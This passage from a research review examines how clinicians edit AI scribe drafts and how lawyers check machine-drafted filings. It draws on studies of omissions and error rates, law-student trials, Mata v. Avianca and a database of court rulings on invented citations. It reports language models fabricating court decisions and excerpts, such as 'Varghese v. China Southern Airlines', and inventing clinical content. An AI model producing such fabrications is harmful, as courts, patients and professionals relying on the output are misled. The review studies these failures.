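Other evidence confirms that notes written without AI have gaps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and missing facts were the most common kind in the larger of the two collections. The counts are best read as an upper limit, because the models were strict and no clinician confirmed their findings.

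Studies disagree on whether clinicians or AI scribes write more thorough notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 notes by clinicians scored 3.94 out of 5 for thoroughness, and AI notes on the same appointments scored 4.56. But Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, cite a comparison with 11 scribes in which the human notes were more thorough. The rate of omissions in notes written from scratch evidently varies, so a study of omissions needs its own from-scratch notes for comparison.

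### What clinicians change in notes of recorded visits

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final notes at the University of California, Irvine, where clinics used two commercial scribes. They sampled 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, from September 2024 to August 2025.

Software marked 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. The researchers grouped these into 713 edited passages, and eight coders labelled each passage with one or more of 11 codes, such as "medication" or "symptom". The coders' agreement was moderate, at 0.57. Two of the researchers then identified five recurring themes.

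| Theme | Example | Effect on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Revising factual details | A hospital admission becomes an emergency department visit | Changes a fact |
| Adding specialty detail | A general description of a hand becomes findings for each finger | Adds facts |
| Adjusting certainty | "Due to" becomes "likely due to" | Changes the strength of a claim |
| Using standard chart language | "Lexapro" becomes "escitalopram", the same drug | Mostly rewords |
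| Reorganising and condensing | Long paragraphs become bullet points | Rearranges or shortens |

Tests, procedures and other orders came up in 40.0 percent of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3 percent and medication in 27.3 percent, while changes of terminology and tone were much rarer. These figures don't establish that clinicians mostly correct facts, because the codes record the subject of an edit, not its purpose. A medication edit could be correcting a wrong dose or deleting a paragraph that repeats the right dose. None of the 11 codes covers moving or shortening text, although the researchers found enough of both to make them a theme.

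*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts with clinicians' final notes. Clinicians mainly deleted, merged and reframed text, and some changed very little.

Even edits that change facts do not prove that the draft was wrong. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the draft or the final note was correct. One clinician changed "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc". The researchers treat this as replacing a lay description with a medical one, but a worn disc and a bulging disc are different findings, so it could equally have been a correction.

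The sample also included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it shows how they change drafts but not how often they sign them unchanged or what they overlook.

### Reasons for editing

The same research group asked 30 Irvine clinicians why they edit drafts (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, which includes correcting misheard words and remarks credited to the wrong speaker. More mentioned a professional, readable style (26), completeness and specialty detail (25), and billing, legal and evidence requirements (25).

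Edits that change how certain a note sounds show how these motives overlap. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text, they added hedges more often than they removed them. In the French medical abstracts, by contrast, students left nearly all the overstated uses of "may" in place. The clinicians had an advantage over the students because they knew how sure they were.

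One clinician told the interviewers that writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" gave legal protection if the diagnosis later changed. A hedge in a signed note may therefore reflect careful thought about the patient or a habit of cautious wording. The hedging analysis covered only the text that clinicians replaced, so it does not show how many overconfident statements they left alone.

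### Omissions in a conversation

A wrong statement in a draft can prompt the physician to correct it. If the draft puts the pain in the left knee, a physician who has just examined the right one may notice at once. When the draft omits a fact, the physician has to remember it without a prompt.

The interviewed clinicians often had to add to the drafts which symptoms the patient had denied. If a patient says she has had no chest pain and the draft leaves this out, the note still reads well, but the next physician cannot tell whether anyone asked.

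Replaying the recording would help only partly, because the physician would still have to judge which remarks belong in the note. The recording may also no longer exist. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribe products, reports that they differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts.

Audio recordings miss some facts, such as a patient pointing to a rash. Several Irvine clinicians now describe such things aloud so the software can include them. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe wrote up 100 simulated medication histories and omitted 358 details when it had only audio, but 10 when it also had video. A reviewer checking the note against the audio could not have found most of the 358 omissions.

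O'Kane and colleagues, as well as Sorin and Klang, argue that reviewers find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Their reasoning is strong, but there is little direct evidence about physicians. Fox and colleagues note that in the study of planted errors in patient replies, physicians caught omissions about as often as wrong statements. Those physicians had the patient's message on the screen, but a physician checking a visit note has no such message.

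The evidence about software is clearer. Fox and colleagues gave language models pairs of notes, one with an error, and tested whether the models scored the faulty note lower. Eight versions of the checker succeeded 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was added or altered content, but 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was an omission, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Counting omissions

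Physicians at UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, rated 356 drafts of their own visit notes for Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. They reported omissions in 18 percent of the drafts, invented content in 11.5 percent, and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3 percent. An omission meant something the physician would have included when writing without AI. This definition compares the draft with a note the physician only imagined writing, and the Seoul physicians often left out items they might have said belonged in their notes.

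In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that omissions made up 23.1 percent of all errors in 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes. Other published estimates range from 54 to 86 percent. Fox and Markham's team works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI output, and used language models as reviewers.

To see how much the reviewing standard matters, they had one model judge the same 1,295 suspected errors of all kinds under two instructions. The model confirmed 9.3 percent when told to reject any suspected error it reasonably could, and 79.0 percent when told to apply the standard of an informal check before signing. Published error rates for different scribes are therefore hard to compare unless the reviewers used the same standard.

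Omissions are also hard to judge because notes repeat information. The main reviewers in that study did not count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note, which explained 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers sampled. A physician who looks under "allergies" might well count an allergy recorded elsewhere as missing.

O'Kane and colleagues found that average quality scores did not consistently match clinical safety. In the Seoul ratings, for example, one invented splint in 50 drafts would hardly change an average. O'Kane and colleagues also report that few studies measure how much editing the drafts need. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call for standard measures of error and comparisons with other ways of taking notes.

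### How the notes bear on the six predictions

The prediction that signed texts stay close to the draft has good support. On a scale of shared wording from 0 to 1, the Seoul physicians' edited notes scored 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the notes they had written an hour earlier. Five of the six physicians followed this pattern. The sixth rewrote more, producing notes about equally close to both. Song and colleagues did not compare notes between physicians, so they did not test whether drafts make notes more alike.

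The UC Davis data support the prediction that the amount of editing is a poor guide to how carefully physicians review drafts. The scribe's supplier measured editing by dividing the words added, deleted or substituted by the length of the final note, which is HTER without shifts. The median was 9.0 percent over 960 notes, and physicians left 14.9 percent of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent.

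The ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet the typical note in their specialty had 34.4 percent of its words changed, compared with 8.3 percent for family physicians. Taylor and colleagues studied few of these specialists and did not match ratings to edits note by note, but the specialists evidently changed a lot of text that they did not consider unsafe.

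This also fits the first half of the prediction that reviewers make needless changes while missing errors. Testing the second half requires counting errors in the signed notes, which none of these studies did, apart from the check on the invented splint.

The evidence on time is mixed. The Seoul study did not measure typing, so we cannot tell from it whether typing fell more than time. In ordinary clinics, O'Kane and colleagues report that physicians typed a smaller share of their notes, while the notes often grew longer. In a randomised trial they describe, only one of two scribes saved time compared with usual practice. *Beyond Time Saved* also reports only modest savings across several hospitals. These results roughly fit the prediction, though typing a smaller share of a longer note does not necessarily mean typing less.

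The prediction that better drafts will leave fluent errors, and that physicians will catch a smaller share of them, is untested for clinical notes. Drafts do contain fluent errors. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, but no physician edited those notes. In a study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, but the study did not vary the quality of the drafts.

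None of these studies has tested whether a second reader inherits errors from an edited note. Sorin and Klang propose tracking errors from the visit to the draft, the signed note and every later document that draws on it. In one of their examples, a draft leaves out a patient's breathlessness, so the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it.

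## Lawyers who sign machine-drafted documents

Researchers have run several randomised trials of legal drafting with language models, but the participants were law students. The trials measured speed and quality and provide little evidence about checking. For practising lawyers, the evidence is mostly court decisions about filings that cited nonexistent cases. These decisions document failures to check but don't show how common they are.

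### Four tasks with GPT-4

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, report a trial from the summer of 2023 with 59 students and recent graduates of the University of Minnesota's law school. Each participant did four tasks:

- a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit
- a contract between a homeowner and a house painter
- a page of an employee handbook about breaks for pumping breast milk
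- a memo advising a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product

The researchers randomly gave half of the participants GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other half GPT-4 for the handbook and the memo. Everyone had watched about two hours of training videos, which taught them to assess an assignment themselves before asking the model. One of the researchers graded each task without knowing who had used GPT-4.

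| Task | Grade without GPT-4 (out of 4) | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without | Minutes with | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 | 32% |
| Handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 | 21% |
| Memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 | 12% |

All four time savings were statistically significant, but grades improved significantly only on the contract. On the complaint and the contract, weaker students gained the most. The memo, for which students had to read four court decisions and give advice, had the smallest time saving. Its grades were slightly lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

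The students timed themselves and earned a flat fee, and their instructions described a client who wanted to pay as little as possible. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers who bill by the hour have the opposite incentive. The trial also provides little evidence about false statements. For three of the tasks, the students received the legal rules, terms or cases they needed, so GPT-4 had little occasion to invent any, and the main results are grades and completion times rather than error counts.

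### Newer tools and invented material

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer kinds of tool. They used o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal research product that retrieves legal sources and supplies them to a language model. The trial took place in October and November 2024, according to its registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The tasks included writing an email to a client and analysing a complaint.

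Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. An earlier version of the paper, also called *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gives the results for each tool. The productivity figures are for the five of six tasks that showed significant gains.

| | o1-preview | Vincent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality compared with no AI | Higher | Higher |
| Gain in productivity | 34% to 140% | 38% to 115% |
| Invented cases or facts | Some | About as many as with no AI |

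The journal version revises the gains to between 50 and 130 percent, which would mean doing the same work in 33 to 57 percent less time.

Some of the students with o1-preview submitted invented material, although they could have checked everything before handing it in. This is the closest the trials come to measuring retained errors, but the comparison covers only the finished work, so it doesn't show how many inventions the students found and removed.

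The trial reported in LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) had no practising lawyers, although the article quotes a claim that the tools improve "human lawyers' work". A trial by Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at Minnesota, published in April 2026, also had none. About 100 students took part. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, they summarised the law from a set of materials, answered questions about it, applied it to a client's facts in a memo and then revised the memo. One group had AI for the first and last tasks, the other only for the last. Midwest Frontier AI's blog identifies the model as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

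In the revision task, the students wrote the memo and the model helped to improve it, which is the reverse of post-editing. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that this sometimes made the stronger memos worse, so some students accepted changes they should have refused. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) also studied law students, 206 of them, but tested summaries and highlighting of complaints instead of drafts. None of these trials observed practising lawyers editing machine drafts at work.

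### Mata v. Avianca, from draft to discovery

The best-documented failure by practising lawyers occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. In the June 2023 opinion that penalised them, Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what they did from their filings and testimony.

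Steven Schwartz did the research. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit. The answer supported this position but cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. Schwartz confirmed two of its cases in the firm's research service, but he could not find the full text of one invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched for it before he first cited it or only afterwards.

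Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for grammar and style. "I was basically looking for a flow," he testified. Because he had trusted Schwartz for more than 25 years, he looked up none of the cited cases and, as far as the evidence shows, asked him nothing about his research. LoDuca had read the document as someone might read a translation without its source text, and he missed the invented cases because they were fluent.

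Avianca's lawyers replied on March 15 that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support the points Mata's lawyers cited them for. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. The judge then searched for the cases himself, could not find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

On April 25, LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared, with excerpts of the invented decisions attached. A careful reader would have seen that they were fake. In *Varghese*, a claim by a widow or relative over the death of George Varghese turned into a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board on an overbooked flight. The lawyers admitted the truth a month later. Castel fined the two of them and their firm $5,000 jointly. According to Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), he also made them write to Mata and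 to each judge named as an author of the fake opinions.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and much of his reasoning concerns what they did after Avianca's reply. He wrote that the case would have looked quite different if they had confessed in March. The fine therefore punished their dishonesty as well as their failure to check.

### Counting the court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of such decisions from around the world. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin generally defines an entry as a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

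*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most entries concern people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In October, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries involving lawyers and found 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to that point. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American lawyer entries.

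In one of the 2026 rulings, *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in February. She named two legal research companies, Casetext and vLex, among her sources, and the court did not establish where the errors came from. It wrote that she would probably have paid less had she "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". vLex makes Vincent, the tool that added no inventions in the student trial. The ruling doesn't contradict that result, since nobody knows whether Vincent contributed to the errors. It does show that a lawyer can use professional sources and still file false material.

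The quarterly count for all countries has fallen through 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools. That is plausible, but lawyers may also be checking more, and courts take time to rule on faulty filings. In 2025 he suspected there were many more cases than he had found, but he now thinks there are not that many, all things considered.

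### Why the database gives no error rate

Translation researchers had both the draft and the finished text, so they could calculate the share of errors that post-editors caught. The database doesn't allow this calculation for lawyers because it leaves out errors, such as invented cases, that they removed before filing. It also leaves out filings that had no errors.

Nobody knows the number of filings either. If American lawyers had filed 100,000 AI-drafted documents in the period that produced those 361 entries for 2026, the entries would amount to 0.36 percent of the filings. If they had filed a million, the figure would be 0.036 percent. We couldn't judge from either percentage how well lawyers check, because we don't know how many invented cases the drafts contained.

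The database also over-represents errors that are easy to find. Anyone can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but someone has to read the decision to discover that it does not support the point. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of invented case law and seven of misrepresented case law. With so many cases missing, the opposing lawyers had a strong reason to examine the whole filing. In a filing where every case exists, seven misrepresented ones might well go unnoticed.

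The decisions show that invented citations get filed, either because reviewers missed them or because nobody reviewed them, but not how often this happens. Even large firms have filed them. In 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading firm that advises OpenAI on deploying AI responsibly, apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion with fabricated citations and misquoted statutes, according to The News' *Lawyering is thinking*.

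### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a document in a federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a reasonable case for changing it. The certification is based on the lawyer's knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule applies to whoever signs, so LoDuca could not rely on Schwartz having written the document. A firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. A mere mistake about the law is not enough for a penalty, as Castel notes, but an invented decision does not count as existing law.

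The American Bar Association, the largest organisation of American lawyers, addressed language models in Formal Opinion 512 of 2024, which is advisory. The opinion says lawyers should verify what a model produces, but that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill AI). It also tells managing lawyers to set clear policies. The California bar's 2023 guidance is stricter in tone and tells lawyers to "critically review, validate, and correct" the output (quoted by Choi and colleagues).

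Some courts now have more specific rules. Florida changed its rules in 2026 so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That wording covers misrepresented cases as well as invented ones. By signing, a lawyer promises that someone checked, but the judge has no record of what the lawyer opened or read.

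Using a specialised tool does not remove the duty. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2025) examined leading legal research products that retrieve real sources, and UNC Law Library gives the products' error rates as 17 to 33 percent. Those rates are for answers no lawyer had yet reviewed, and the products have probably improved since. In *United States v. Farris*, another 2026 appeals court decision, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

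### Citations and missing arguments

Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, lists what can catch each kind of mistake. The table's last column adds who would benefit from finding the mistake.

| Mistake in the brief | What catches it | Who gains from finding it |
|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Looking up the citation | The opponent |
| A real case that does not support the point | Reading the case | The opponent |
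| A case that a later court has overturned | A citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat a case | The opponent |
| A needless concession or a missing argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Only the client |

Software can do the first check, whether a cited case exists, in seconds. The Free Law Project's tool compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection, but it does not check whether a real case supports the argument.

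A reader can find a false quotation by searching the decision for the words, but not once someone has paraphrased it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained in January that a brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A reader comparing the two versions would have seen edits where the false quotations had been, but the remaining errors were harder to detect.

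Checking the citations in a brief won't reveal an argument that the brief omits. In the example of the warehouse worker who fell, the employer's lawyers would probably find the similar case that she lost, since it helps them. They would have no reason to mention an argument that her lawyer had overlooked. The opponent and the judge expose invented citations, but neither has the job of improving her case, so an omission like this will hardly ever lead to a decision that Charlotin could collect. She could still lose the lawsuit because of it. By contrast, some lawyers who file invented citations still win because they were right on the merits, Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

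Drafts do contain omissions of this kind. Hicks reports tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. It is unknown how many of the dropped arguments a lawyer would restore.

A column published by Thomson Reuters warns that lawyers who accept a machine draft skip the thinking that writing one requires. The Bednar trial is some evidence against the strongest version of this worry, because students who had used AI to summarise the law did not reason worse about it when they later worked without AI. But those students had to write the next memo themselves, unlike a lawyer who edits a finished brief.

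### Which predictions the legal evidence tests

The trials come closest to testing the prediction about typing and time, one of the six drawn from translation. The students took 12 to 32 percent less time with GPT-4, which is in the range of many post-editing studies, but nobody reports how much less they typed, so the prediction is only half tested.

Choi and colleagues did not measure whether work done with GPT-4 was more alike. The graders noticed no "cookie cutter" documents, and the paper suggests this may be because the students had edited the output. But this was the graders' impression, and in the translation studies, readers missed similarities that researchers found only by counting words.

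The predictions about edit rates and needless changes are untested, since testing them requires both the machine draft and the signed document. Law firms could easily collect these pairs, but confidentiality may prevent them from sharing the documents. The Delaware correction is a single example of edits that were not a sign of care.

Invented cases fit the prediction that the errors left in a signed text will be fluent ones. The best evidence on whether lawyers catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve comes from a different profession. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool judged job applications less well than recruiters with a weaker one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to the same loss of attention that Biro and colleagues suspected in physicians. If lawyers behave the same way, they could be checking everything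 else less well even as the number of invented citations falls.

*Mata* illustrates the prediction that a second reader inherits errors from the draft they start with. LoDuca started from Schwartz's finished document and missed every invented case, while Avianca's lawyers started from the law reports and found the problem within two weeks. But motive and effort also differed, since Avianca's lawyers were trying to win and LoDuca barely tried to check.
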